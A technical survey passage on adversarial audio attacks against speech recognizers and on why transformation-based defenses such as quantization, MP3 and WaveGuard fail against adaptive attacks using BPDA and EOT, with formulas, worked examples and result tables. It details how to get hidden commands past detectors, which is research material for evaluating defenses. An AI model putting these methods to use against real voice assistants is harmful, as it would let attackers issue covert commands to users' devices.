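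Suppose one recording in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million recordings, it would flag all 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 other recordings, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. The two-vote detector would do worse, with roughly 700 alarms for every attack it caught.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Someone who gives a voice assistant 20 commands a day would get a false alarm about every five days at a rate of 1%, and about every 500 days at 0.01%.

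Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant used by the public needs an extremely low false alarm rate. They report that WaveGuard caught a very high share of Carlini and Wagner's attacks and of the inaudible Qin attacks, with no false alarms. But they had only 100 clean recordings, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean recordings without a false alarm.

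### What the attacker now has to achieve

Against a system that only transcribes g(x), an adaptive attacker needs f(g(x + δ)) = t, where t now stands for the target phrase. The transcript of the untransformed recording doesn't matter. A detector adds a condition, because both versions now have to produce the phrase:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(g(x+\delta)) = t$$

Hussain and colleagues turn this into an attack on their own defense by adding up two CTC losses, one for each version of the recording:

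$$\text{minimize } c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\text{CTC}(x+\delta,\, t) + c_2\,\text{CTC}(g(x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A single perturbation has to make both transcripts match the target, which can require a louder perturbation, as it did for all five of WaveGuard's transformations. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the system acts only on the transcript of x, the untransformed audio. That transcript has to match the target exactly, but the transcript of the transformed audio can differ from it by up to the alarm threshold. With the filters' threshold of 32%, DeepSpeech could get 7 of the 22 characters in "browse to evil dot com" wrong after filtering without triggering an alarm.

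An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service doesn't need to avoid detection. If the system rejects every recording it flags as adversarial, getting the recording flagged is enough to block the speaker's command.

Each added transformation g adds a condition, but this does not necessarily make the attack much harder. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked a detector for adversarial images that compares a classifier's output on the original image, a version with fewer colors and a smoothed version. On handwritten digits, reducing the image to black and white nearly tripled the average size of the perturbation they needed, while smoothing added nothing. The combined detector was not much stronger than color reduction alone. Rajaratnam and colleagues cite this result and accept that it could apply to their codecs.

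A theoretical result also casts doubt on whether detection is much easier than recovery once the attacker adapts. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every perturbation up to size ε can build a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier gives the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts and gives that input's label.

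The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the clean original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an input and labels it wrongly, so the label is correct.

The search would take far too long to run, so the proof doesn't provide a usable way to recover the words, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For speech, if each transcript is treated as a label and size is measured by peak amplitude, halving ε lowers it by 6 dB. A claim to detect every attack up to -30 dB therefore implies that recovering the correct transcript is possible, at least in principle, for every attack up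 to -36 dB.

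## Why a missing gradient does not stop an attacker: BPDA

An adaptive attacker has to lower a loss that passes through the defense g, such as CTC(g(x + δ), t). When g is a filter or an average, ordinary gradient descent can do this. When g involves rounding, as quantization and MP3 do, the gradient is zero and Carlini and Wagner's basic attack would not change the audio at all. A zero gradient blocks only direct gradient descent through g, and attackers can easily work around it, but several inventors of defenses mistook it for security.

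### One zero in the chain

Write y = g(x) for the transformed recording and L(y) for the loss that the recognizer gives it. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original recording is

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_y L(y)$$

The vector ∇<sub>y</sub>L holds the slope of the loss for each sample of y. The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian J<sub>g</sub> is the change in output sample i per unit change in input sample j. For a quantizer, the Jacobian's entries are zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero whatever the recognizer's gradient is.

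In MP3, the conversions to and from frequency coefficients have usable slopes, but the rounding between them has a slope of zero. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive stages, so the overall slope is also zero. A speech codec that picks the best entry from a codebook has the same problem, because a tiny change in the speech almost never changes which entry it picks.

In practice the attacker may get no gradient at all, not even a zero, because an MP3 encoder is usually a separate program that gradient software can't compute through. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls an operation "differentiable" if standard gradient software can run through it. By that test, quantization and all seven of the paper's codec settings are non-differentiable.

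A missing gradient has no bearing on whether adversarial recordings exist. A recording fools the system if f(g(x + δ)) = t, which depends on the values of g and not on its slopes. A quantizer with a step of 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but it gives no protection because 16-bit recordings contain only whole numbers and pass through it unchanged. With a step of 256, any adversarial recording whose samples are all multiples of 256 also passes through unchanged, even though gradient descent on the true slope can't find it.

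### Gradient masking and its symptoms

Gradient masking is the state in which a defense gives attackers no useful gradient although adversarial inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. A non-differentiable step makes the gradient missing or wrong, randomness makes it vary from run to run, and a very long chain of computations can shrink it to almost nothing or make it explode. They also list five signs that an evaluation has run into the problem:

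- A one-step attack does better than an attack that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack, which uses no gradients from the defended system, does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial inputs where gradient descent finds none.
- Raising the limit on the perturbation does not raise the success rate.

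Each of these would be very odd if the attack were working properly. An attacker with more steps, more information or a looser limit on changes to the recording can ignore the advantage and do what the weaker attacker did. With no limit on changes, the attacker could replace the recording with someone saying the target phrase. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not cover every case.

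The case study covered nine image defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their robustness below what their inventors had claimed.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, showed the second sign on the list. It turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against its inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial images computed on a different network. Athalye and colleagues then reduced its accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50% at the same perturbation size, so adding the encoding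 made the model less robust.

Defense-GAN searches for the picture closest to a given image of a handwritten digit among those a generator network can produce, then uses that picture instead. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial pictures that the generator can produce, so a perfect search would return them unchanged. The real search is imperfect and shifted the pictures slightly, which was often enough to stop the attack. A second attack, designed for the real search, succeeded only 45% of the time. Mel inversion may benefit from similar errors, since much of its protection seems to come from inaccuracies in rebuilding the waveform.

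### Forward through the real thing, backward through a stand-in

An attacker can get around a missing gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation in the forward pass, so the loss is the true loss of the defended system, and uses the gradient of a differentiable approximation in the backward pass.

The simplest stand-in is the identity, the function that returns its input. The argument for it starts from the property g(x) ≈ x. If g(x) is close to x, then the slope of g should be close to the slope of x, which is 1. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix gives

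$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_y L(y)\big|_{y = g(x)}$$

This is the straight-through estimator, which researchers had already used to train networks containing hard thresholds. Against an MP3 step, each round of the attack looks like this:

1. Compress the current recording x + δ with the real encoder and decode it.
2. Run the recognizer on the result and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoded samples.
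3. Change δ by that gradient, as if the codec were not there.

The attacker needs no knowledge of how the encoder works, only a copy to run.

A skeptic could object that being close in value doesn't make two functions close in slope. Rounding with a step of 256 never moves a sample by more than 128, yet its slope is 0 and not 1. The answer is that the slopes do agree over longer distances. If g(x) is always within e of x, then for any change h > 0

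$$1 - \frac{2e}{h} \;\le\; \frac{g(x+h) - g(x)}{h} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{2e}{h}$$

With e = 128 and h = 2,560, the average slope lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Shorter changes also work when the attacker makes thousands of them at once, because rounding preserves a small shift when averaged over many samples. This fits Carlini and Wagner's explanation that the identity worked for them on MP3 because each step is probably wrong, but the errors average out over many steps.

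Some transformations are nowhere near the identity. Thermometer encoding turns one number into ten, so the identity doesn't even have the right shape. In its general form, BPDA uses any differentiable function ĝ that approximates g:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx J_{\hat g}(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_y L(y)\big|_{y = g(x)}$$

For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp. The same method works for a non-differentiable layer in the middle of a network.

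BPDA uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass too, the attack was useless against one defense and many times less effective against another. They also found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with the true gradient, because each step is only approximately correct.

### A quantizer in seven steps

Suppose an attacker uses BPDA on a single sample x, which starts at 200, and wants the quantizer's output g(x) to be 768. The quantizer has a step of 256. The loss is (g(x) - 768)², and each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from x.

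The sample 200 rounds to 256, so the loss is (256 - 768)² = 262,144. The true gradient, 2(g(x) - 768) · g′(x), is zero because g′(x) = 0, so gradient descent never moves the sample from 200. The straight-through estimator sets g′(x) to 1, so the gradient is 2(256 - 768) = -1,024 and the first update moves x up by 102.4.

| Updates made | x | g(x) | Loss | Straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
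| 0 | 200.0 | 256 | 262,144 | -1,024 |
| 1 | 302.4 | 256 | 262,144 | -1,024 |
| 2 | 404.8 | 512 | 65,536 | -512 |
| 3 | 456.0 | 512 | 65,536 | -512 |
| 4 | 507.2 | 512 | 65,536 | -512 |
| 5 | 558.4 | 512 | 65,536 | -512 |
| 6 | 609.6 | 512 | 65,536 | -512 |
| 7 | 660.8 | 768 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the seven updates do not change the loss, but each one still moves the sample closer to the next midpoint. An attacker who gave up when a step brought no improvement would have stopped at 302.4.

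The example also shows why the real quantizer should stay in the forward pass. An attacker who left it out and minimized (x - 768)² would also pass the midpoint at 640 on the seventh update, but would then continue towards 768, changing the sample by 568 instead of 461 for the same output.

If the attacker wanted an output of 700, which is not a multiple of 256, x would hover around 640 and the output would flip between 512 and 768. Attack programs therefore keep the best perturbation found so far instead of the last one.

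### When the identity points the right way

Whether the identity will work for a given transformation is partly predictable. Let v be the recognizer's gradient ∇<sub>y</sub>L, and let J be the Jacobian of g with any small jumps smoothed out. An attacker who uses the identity moves the recording by -αv for some small α, and the loss changes by roughly

$$-\alpha \, v^{\top} J \, v$$

The step helps if v<sup>⊤</sup>Jv is positive. For a quantizer in loud passages, J is close to the identity matrix, so the condition always holds.

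A resampler keeps low frequencies and removes high ones, so v<sup>⊤</sup>Jv is the energy of the low-frequency part of v. This energy is never negative, and the attack makes progress, but whatever the attacker adds at high frequencies makes the perturbation louder without reaching the recognizer.

A delay is more dangerous to the attack. At 16,000 samples a second, one cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone takes 16 samples. If a codec returns the recording 8 samples late, which is half a millisecond, everything the attacker adds at 1,000 Hz arrives inverted and raises the loss. Nobody would hear the delay, and the attacker could correct it by shifting the gradient back, but an attack program that overlooks it will fail for reasons unrelated to compression.

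### Which stand-in suits which transformation

| Transformation | Output close to the input, sample by sample? | Backward pass that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Yes, within half a step | Identity, or changes in whole steps |
| Shelf filters | In the pass band | Identity |
| Downsampling and interpolation | At low frequencies | Exact gradient; the identity adds a lot of noise |
| Mean smoothing | At low frequencies | Exact gradient |
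| Median smoothing | Where the waveform changes slowly | Exact gradient, sent to the median sample |
| MP3 | Depends on bitrate and alignment | Identity, in some tests |
| Mel inversion | No | Differentiable copy |
| Linear prediction with noise | No | Differentiable copy with the same noise |

For quantization, Yang and colleagues avoided the gradient problem altogether. They restricted the perturbation to multiples of the step q and minimized

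$$\|q\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC}(x + q\delta,\, t)$$

If δ contains only whole numbers, then g(x + qδ) = g(x) + qδ, because adding a whole number before rounding is the same as adding it afterwards. The perturbation gets through the quantizer untouched, and the quantizer drops out of the gradient. (Yang and colleagues don't explain how they kept δ to whole numbers during the optimization.)

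The drawback is that any change to a sample must be at least 256. A sample at 1,140 needs to rise by only 13 to round up to the next level, and the straight-through estimator can find such small changes. This is probably why Hussain and colleagues, who used the identity, got past a much coarser quantizer with a much quieter perturbation.

Hossen and Hei used BPDA defensively, to protect their adversarial audio puzzles from bots that quantize the sound first. Including the quantizer in their optimization cut the share of quantized puzzles that the recognizer Jasper solved from 16% to 6% and made the puzzles only slightly noisier.

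An attacker can compute gradients through downsampling and smoothing without a differentiable stand-in. Yang and colleagues did this directly for the resampler and the mean filter. For the median filter, they sent the gradient to whichever sample was the median. In a window containing 10, 12, 14, 90, 13, 15 and 11, the median is 13. A small change to that sample changes the output by the same amount, while a small change to any of the other six has no effect. Gradients pass through the maximum of several values in the same way when neural networks are trained.

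Hussain and colleagues used the identity as the gradient approximation for all five of WaveGuard's transformations. The attack bypassed quantization and the shelf filters with small perturbations, but downsampling required a very loud one, so they switched to a differentiable resampler. The identity may have wasted noise on high frequencies that downsampling removes. This explanation is incomplete, because the shelf filters also suppress high frequencies and the attack still bypassed them.

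The identity approximation failed on mel inversion and linear prediction. The rebuilt samples bear almost no relation to the originals, so there is no reason to expect v<sup>⊤</sup>Jv to be positive.

But neither method rounds anything, so both have usable gradients that an attacker can program. The regression weights in linear prediction change smoothly with the samples. For the samples 100, 80, 66 and 50 and a single weight, raising the second sample from 80 to 81 moves the best weight from 0.7988 to 0.8006. Hussain and colleagues rebuilt all of linear prediction in TensorFlow, a software library that computes gradients automatically: the regression for each window, the filtering of the noise and the addition of the overlapping windows. For mel inversion, they did the same with the Fourier transform, the pooling into bands and the rounds of Griffin-Lim. They kept the original implementations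 in the forward pass.

They also used the same fixed seed for the noise generator in the defense and the attack, so the attacker could reproduce the noise exactly. If the operator drew fresh noise for every recording, the attacker would have to prepare for any noise that might be drawn.

The differentiable copy of mel inversion may still give a poor gradient. Griffin-Lim repeats the same steps many times, and Athalye and colleagues list long chains of repeated steps among the causes of gradient masking. The Defense-GAN paper reports an attack on its own defense that computed gradients through the repeated search steps. The attack mostly failed, even with no limit on the perturbation.

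### When the stand-in fails

Hussain and colleagues failed to defeat linear prediction with a BPDA attack that replaced it with the identity function on the backward pass. They first limited the perturbation to 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, then raised the limit to 16,000, at which point the perturbation was louder than the speech. WaveGuard still detected every attack. At both limits, the transcript of the rebuilt audio had an average character error rate of 85% against the target phrase.

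An eightfold increase in the perturbation limit had gained the attacker nothing, which is the last sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. The attack also did poorly without the transformation, where about a third of the characters in the transcripts were wrong, even though an ordinary attack completely defeats the same recognizer. The misleading half of the gradient had interfered with the accurate half. Someone who had stopped at this attack could have reported that the defense withstands perturbations louder than the speaker. Hussain and colleagues recognized the problem and built the differentiable version, which defeated the detector with perturbations of about 2,200.

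When an attack fails, the cause may therefore be a poor stand-in, so the failure alone doesn't show that the defense works. The codec results of Chen and colleagues are a harder case. They attacked a system that identifies which of ten people is speaking, allowing changes of up to 0.002 of full scale (about 66 on the 16-bit scale). Using the identity function as a stand-in, they defeated quantization and also MP3 and AAC at variable bitrates. They report that the same stand-in failed against Opus, Speex, AMR, MP3 and AAC at constant bitrates.

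Their own figures suggest that the problem was in the attack. A ten-step attack that ignored the codecs had already cut the system's accuracy to 17% with Opus, 7% with Speex and 0% with constant-bitrate MP3. Running the attack through the codec, with the identity function replacing it on the backward pass, did no better. An attacker who knows about a codec can always ignore it, so an attacker who gains nothing from that knowledge is using it badly.

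A black-box attack did gain from including the codec. It estimates the gradient by adding noise to a recording many times and comparing the system's scores, so it needs no stand-in for the codec. With constant-bitrate AAC, accuracy under this attack fell from 76% to 23% once the attacker's queries passed through the codec. At variable bitrates, including the codec made the attack less effective.

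Chen and colleagues found that the constant-bitrate codecs were much further from the identity function than the variable-bitrate ones, and that their output was misaligned in time with the input. They attribute this to how these codecs distribute bits, and suggest realigning the two waveforms or finding a better approximation of the codec. The type of bitrate may matter less than how heavily the codec compresses, since the variable-bitrate settings reduced accuracy on clean speech by at most 0.2 percentage points and the constant-bitrate settings reduced it by 3 to 11.

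Prescott and colleagues also got mixed results with the identity. They combined it with averaging over small amounts of random noise and attacked Whisper with changes of up to 0.005 of full scale. Whisper got 59% of the words wrong behind MP3 at 8 kbit/s, but only 22% behind Opus at 4.5 kbit/s. An earlier attack that ignored Opus and had a fifth of the amplitude caused almost as many errors, 19%. Opus probably doesn't reproduce the waveform closely enough at such a low bitrate for the identity to be a fair approximation.

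They also checked whether the optimizer was making progress by tracking how much the attack changed its loss. With neural codecs, the loss barely changed when the identity was the stand-in for the codec's gradient, but it changed much more with a stand-in that softened the codec's choice of codebook entries. Any evaluation can include this check with almost no extra work. If the loss has hardly changed, the attack's low success rate is little evidence that the defense works.

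The identity approximation remains popular because it takes little computation. For example, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cleans recordings with a diffusion model before they reach a detector of synthetic speech, and tests this defense with the identity because computing gradients through the diffusion process takes too much computation. The attack takes 20 steps on 240 recordings. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, because an attacker can take the extra time.

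In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) built strong adaptive attacks on image compression. The attacks broke compressors whose output looks unrealistic, but compressors that produce realistic images were substantially harder to attack. They conclude from their analysis that gradient masking does not explain this difference, and suggest that keeping the output close to the distribution of natural images itself gives some robustness.

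## Random transformations and averaging over them: EOT

Every attack so far has relied on the defense processing a recording the same way each time. A defender can instead randomly choose settings such as the codec's bitrate, the filter's cutoff, the sampling rate or the position of the rounding grid for each recording. The attacker may know the range of settings but not which one will be used, so a perturbation fitted to one setting may fail under another.

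### Noisy gradients

BPDA gets the attacker past operations such as rounding, which have no usable gradient. Random transformations pose a different obstacle. A low-pass filter with a random cutoff, for example, has a usable gradient on every run, but that gradient changes from run to run.

An image defense that Athalye and colleagues examined shows how this can make an evaluation misleading. The defense resizes each picture to a random size and pads it at a random position, which gives about 12,500 combinations. Its inventors attacked it by averaging over a small, fixed set of combinations, and the classifier still got 32.8% of the pictures right. They dismissed averaging over more combinations as computationally impossible.

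But the attacker doesn't have to go through all the combinations. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at random at every step, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a study of networks that label every pixel of an image, also reports that random transformations seemed to work well until the attack averaged over them.

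### The gradient of an average

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed the method, called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), to fool classifiers with physical objects, which can be photographed from any angle (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017). Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Write g<sub>r</sub> for the transformation with random setting r. The attacker minimizes the average loss over all settings:

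$$\text{minimize } \; \mathbb{E}_r \big[ L(g_r(x+\delta)) \big]$$

If there are finitely many settings with probabilities p<sub>r</sub>, this average is a weighted sum of losses. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so

$$\nabla_\delta \sum_r p_r \, L(g_r(x+\delta)) = \sum_r p_r \, \nabla_\delta L(g_r(x+\delta))$$

The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient. The same holds for a continuous range of settings, provided the loss has no jumps. The attacker estimates the right-hand side by drawing K settings and averaging their gradients:

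$$\nabla_\delta \, \mathbb{E}_r \big[ L(g_r(x+\delta)) \big] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta L(g_{r_k}(x+\delta))$$

If the random error in a single gradient has standard deviation σ, the error in the average of K independent gradients has standard deviation σ/√K. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many gradients. The formula doesn't include the number of possible settings, which is why 12,500 combinations were no obstacle.

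A poor estimate of the gradient can still be useful, because many attacks use only its sign for each audio sample. Suppose the true slope is 0.1 and the random error has a standard deviation of 1. The estimated sign is then right 54% of the time with one draw, 66% with 16 draws, and 84% with 100. Even the 54% adds up over thousands of steps on 64,000 samples, so an attacker can use a single draw per step and rely on the many steps to average out the error.

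A defender might use a low-pass filter with a cutoff drawn at random between 3,000 and 7,000 Hz. A change at 5,000 Hz gets through on about half the draws, so its average gradient is about half as large. A change below 3,000 Hz always gets through, so the optimizer will tend to move the perturbation into that range, much as it would if the defender always used a 3,000 Hz cutoff.

### A rounding grid that moves

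Quantization can be randomized too. The defender adds a random offset u to each sample, rounds to the nearest multiple of q, and subtracts the offset again:

$$g_u(x) = q \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x+u}{q}\right) - u, \qquad u \text{ uniform between } -q/2 \text{ and } q/2$$

If q = 256, the fixed grid always turns a sample of 1,000 into 1,024. With an offset of -120, the defender adds the offset to get 880, rounds that to 768, then subtracts the offset to return 888. An offset of -50 gives 1,074, and an offset of 90 gives 934. Over all offsets, the output is spread evenly between 872 and 1,128, and its average is exactly 1,000.

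The same is true of any other sample value, so the average output equals the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[g_u(x)] = x$$

The average output has a slope of 1, whereas the fixed quantizer had a slope of zero, so averaging restores the gradient that rounding removed. The error of a single output has a standard deviation of about 74, the same as on a fixed grid, and averaging 16 outputs reduces it to about 18.

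An attacker who applies EOT by averaging gradients over random offsets gets a gradient of zero, because for any one offset, g<sub>u</sub> is still a staircase with a slope of zero almost everywhere. The average output does rise with the input, but only because a few draws cross a midpoint and jump by a full step, and the individual slopes don't include those jumps. The rule for swapping gradient and average requires a loss without jumps, so it fails here.

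The straight-through estimator from the previous section fixes the problem. If the defender draws a separate offset for every sample, the rounding error e is uniform between -128 and 128 whatever the sample's value. The defense then does nothing except add uniform noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[L(g_u(x))] = \mathbb{E}_e[L(x+e)]$$

The right-hand side has no jumps, and its gradient is the average of the recognizer's gradients at the noisy recordings. That is exactly what an attacker computes by treating each rounding as the identity and averaging over draws. For a fixed grid the identity was an approximation, but for this random one it is correct. (With a single offset for the whole recording, the average output is still x, but the errors in different samples are linked and the identity is approximate again.)

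A fixed quantization grid erased perturbations only in quiet passages, and randomizing the grid also removes that protection. With a random grid, a faint perturbation in a pause survives on average, although with a lot of noise added.

### Combining EOT with BPDA

The two methods fit together easily. The attacker applies BPDA, with a stand-in ĝ, to each of K random draws and averages the results:

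$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_{\hat g_{r_k}}(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_y L(y)\big|_{y = g_{r_k}(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues used this combination against two random, non-differentiable image transformations from Guo and colleagues. One drops random pixels and fills them in again, and the other rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues had attributed part of their defense's strength to the attacker not knowing the random choices. An attacker can average over a codec's rate in the same way.

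More draws reduce the noise in the gradient, but they can't correct a stand-in that points the wrong way. A bad stand-in seems to have skewed the original test of an image defense called the "barrage of random transforms". As *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes it, the barrage picks from ten groups of operations, including JPEG compression and added noise, and randomizes their order and settings. It looked strong when its inventors tested it with EOT and BPDA together. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the BPDA part of that test was ineffective and had probably overstated the robustness. They then tuned a defense of this type to be as strong as they could make it, and showed with a better attack that it was not robust either.

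### Averaging over rooms

The best-known use of EOT on speech was meant to overcome room echo rather than a defense. An attack played through a loudspeaker has to work in a room the attacker has never measured. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) simulated rooms with different sizes, echo times, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. A simulated room is a linear filter, so the attack can compute its gradient exactly and doesn't need a differentiable substitute.

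They generated 1,000 rooms to compute the perturbations and drew one at random at each gradient step. The first stage lowered the limit on the perturbation's peak whenever the attack worked in a single random room. The second stage raised the limit by 300 or 400 on the 16-bit scale and required the attack to work in every room in a random set. They tested 100 recordings on Google's Lingvo recognizer in 100 new rooms.

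| Input played in the simulated test rooms | Sentences exactly right | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 31% | 15.4% |
| Attacks computed without rooms | 0% | – |
| Room-robust attack, limit raised by 300 | 63% | 14.5% |
| Room-robust attack, limit raised by 400 | 65% | 13.8% |
| Room-robust attack, made less audible | 50% | 23.0% |

Lingvo transcribed the attacker's phrases exactly about twice as often as it did ordinary speech, which had not been optimized for echo. However, every listener heard noise in the room-robust recordings, and 83% did in the less audible version, compared with 6% for clean speech. The attack also did not fully work through a real loudspeaker. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (2021) describes an attack called Imperio, another variant of EOT for speech that also simulates room echo.

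Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard against a recreation of the attack whose perturbation survives 1,000 rooms. Their version of the attack had a success rate of 47%, but the detector still classified 95% of the recordings correctly with quantization and 100% with every other transformation.

The attack did become somewhat more robust in general. For most transformations, the transcript changed less than it did for the inaudible attack, and recovering the speaker's words was much harder. In the "hey google cancel my medical appointment" example, Lingvo wrote "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment" after mel inversion. This transcript kept one word of the command and none of the speaker's sentence, and the change was still large enough for the defense to detect the attack.

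EOT protects a perturbation only against the transformations it averages over. Rooms spread sound over time, but they don't round samples or replace the voice with noise, and they probably never suppress high frequencies as sharply as WaveGuard's shelf filters. *CommanderSong* showed the same limit: songs prepared for random noise survived noise but mostly failed after downsampling. WaveGuard's result therefore comes from a non-adaptive test. It shows that robustness to echo doesn't carry over to WaveGuard's transformations, but not how the defense would perform against an attacker who averages over them.

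### What randomness still buys

The defender's most obvious gain is that the attack needs more computation, since averaging over K random draws takes K times as long. Chen and colleagues measured how many draws an attacker needs against a speaker recognition network that they had also trained on adversarial examples. When the defense was random added noise, the attack stopped improving at about 50 draws per step. It took 275 draws per step against a defense that clusters similar feature frames from random starting points, so a 100-step attack would run the network 27,500 times instead of 100.

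Athalye and colleagues don't count a slower attack as security, since an attacker can take the extra time. But here, even after more draws had stopped helping the attacker, the network with clustering identified 61% of attacked speakers correctly, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this gain to the variety that random clustering added to the training data, so placing a random step in front of an already trained recognizer might not bring the same benefit.

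Randomness is more effective against attackers who can only query the system, because random changes in the scores can obscure the small differences these attackers use to estimate a gradient. In the same experiments, both random defenses stayed effective against most such attacks.

Randomness also helps because an attack may work on only some draws of the transformation. If it works on 30% of them, an attacker who can try five times still has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender can transcribe several random versions and take a majority vote, but this helps only against attacks that work on less than half of the draws. With five versions, the attack that works on 30% of draws succeeds only 16% of the time, while one that works on 70% succeeds 84% of the time.

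In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) defended the recognizer DeepSpeech2 by running 16 randomly noised copies of the audio through it and taking a vote on each word. One version of the defense trains the recognizer on noisy speech, while the other leaves it unchanged and cleans the noisy copies with a non-differentiable noise filter. Their targeted attack used the straight-through estimator and averaged 16 gradients per step. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio the attack needed, where lower means a louder perturbation.

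| Defense | Word error rate, clean | Ratio the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 | 9% | 16 dB |
| Weaker noise, retrained | 11% | 14 dB |
| Weaker noise, unchanged recognizer | 17% | 10 dB |
| Stronger noise, retrained | 14% | 8 dB |
| Stronger noise, unchanged recognizer | 31% | 5 dB |

With the defenses in place, the attacker still got close to the target phrase every time, with 3% to 8% of the words wrong. But the strongest defense forced the attacker to make the perturbation 22 dB louder, or about 13 times the amplitude, though it also nearly quadrupled the errors on clean speech. Some of the extra loudness may be due to the attack averaging over only 16 random draws, since the speaker recognition attack kept improving up to about 50 draws against the same kind of noise.

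Added Gaussian noise also comes with a proof, which no other transformation discussed so far has. If the noisy recognizer stays within a given word error rate of a sentence with probability p above one half, then it does so more than half the time for any perturbation whose total size (the square root of its summed squares) is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right)$$

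where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ<sup>-1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee is real but tiny. With the stronger noise (σ = 0.02 of full scale) and p = 0.9, R is about 0.026. Spread over the 64,000 samples of a four-second clip, that allows a typical change of about 3 on the 16-bit scale. Olivier and Raj add that certifying a single recording takes thousands of runs.

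WaveGuard's evaluation did not test its linear-prediction defense against an attacker who could not predict the noise. The defense is random by design, but Hussain and colleagues fixed the noise seed for both defense and attack to give the attacker complete knowledge. Under the usual white-box assumption, the attacker knows how the defender draws random numbers but not which ones will come up. Fixing the seed made the defense deterministic, so the attack never had to average over random draws of the noise.

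Fresh noise for every recording would make the attack harder, though how much harder is difficult to guess. The energy that Gaussian noise adds to a single frequency in a single frame varies by 5 or 6 dB from draw to draw, and a perturbation fitted to one draw may depend on those particular values. But the recognizer must already tolerate this variation to transcribe ordinary speech after the same treatment. An attacker would presumably draw new noise at each step, as Qin and colleagues did with rooms, and accept a louder perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to an image. WaveGuard's figures for linear prediction may therefore understate what an attacker needs when the operator doesn't fix the random seed.

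## How much louder the adaptive attacks had to be

BPDA and EOT give the attacker a usable gradient, but the perturbation they produce is usually louder than one that fools an undefended recognizer. The extra loudness measures what the defender has gained. If the perturbation has a relative loudness of L<sub>0</sub> without the transformation and L<sub>g</sub> with it, its peak amplitude has grown by a factor of

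$$10^{(L_g - L_0)/20}$$

### The price of each transformation

Three papers from 2018 to 2021 measured this increase for targeted attacks on DeepSpeech.

| Transformation | Attack by | Undefended | With the transformation | Increase | Amplitude ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise at -30 dB | Carlini and Wagner | -31 dB | about -21 dB | about 10 dB | 3.2 |
| MP3 | Carlini and Wagner | -31 dB | about -16 dB | about 15 dB | 5.6 |
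| Mean of seven samples | Yang and colleagues | -36.1 dB | -25.6 dB | 10.4 dB | 3.3 |
| Median of seven samples | Yang and colleagues | -36.1 dB | -23.6 dB | 12.5 dB | 4.2 |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | Yang and colleagues | -36.1 dB | -21.4 dB | 14.6 dB | 5.4 |
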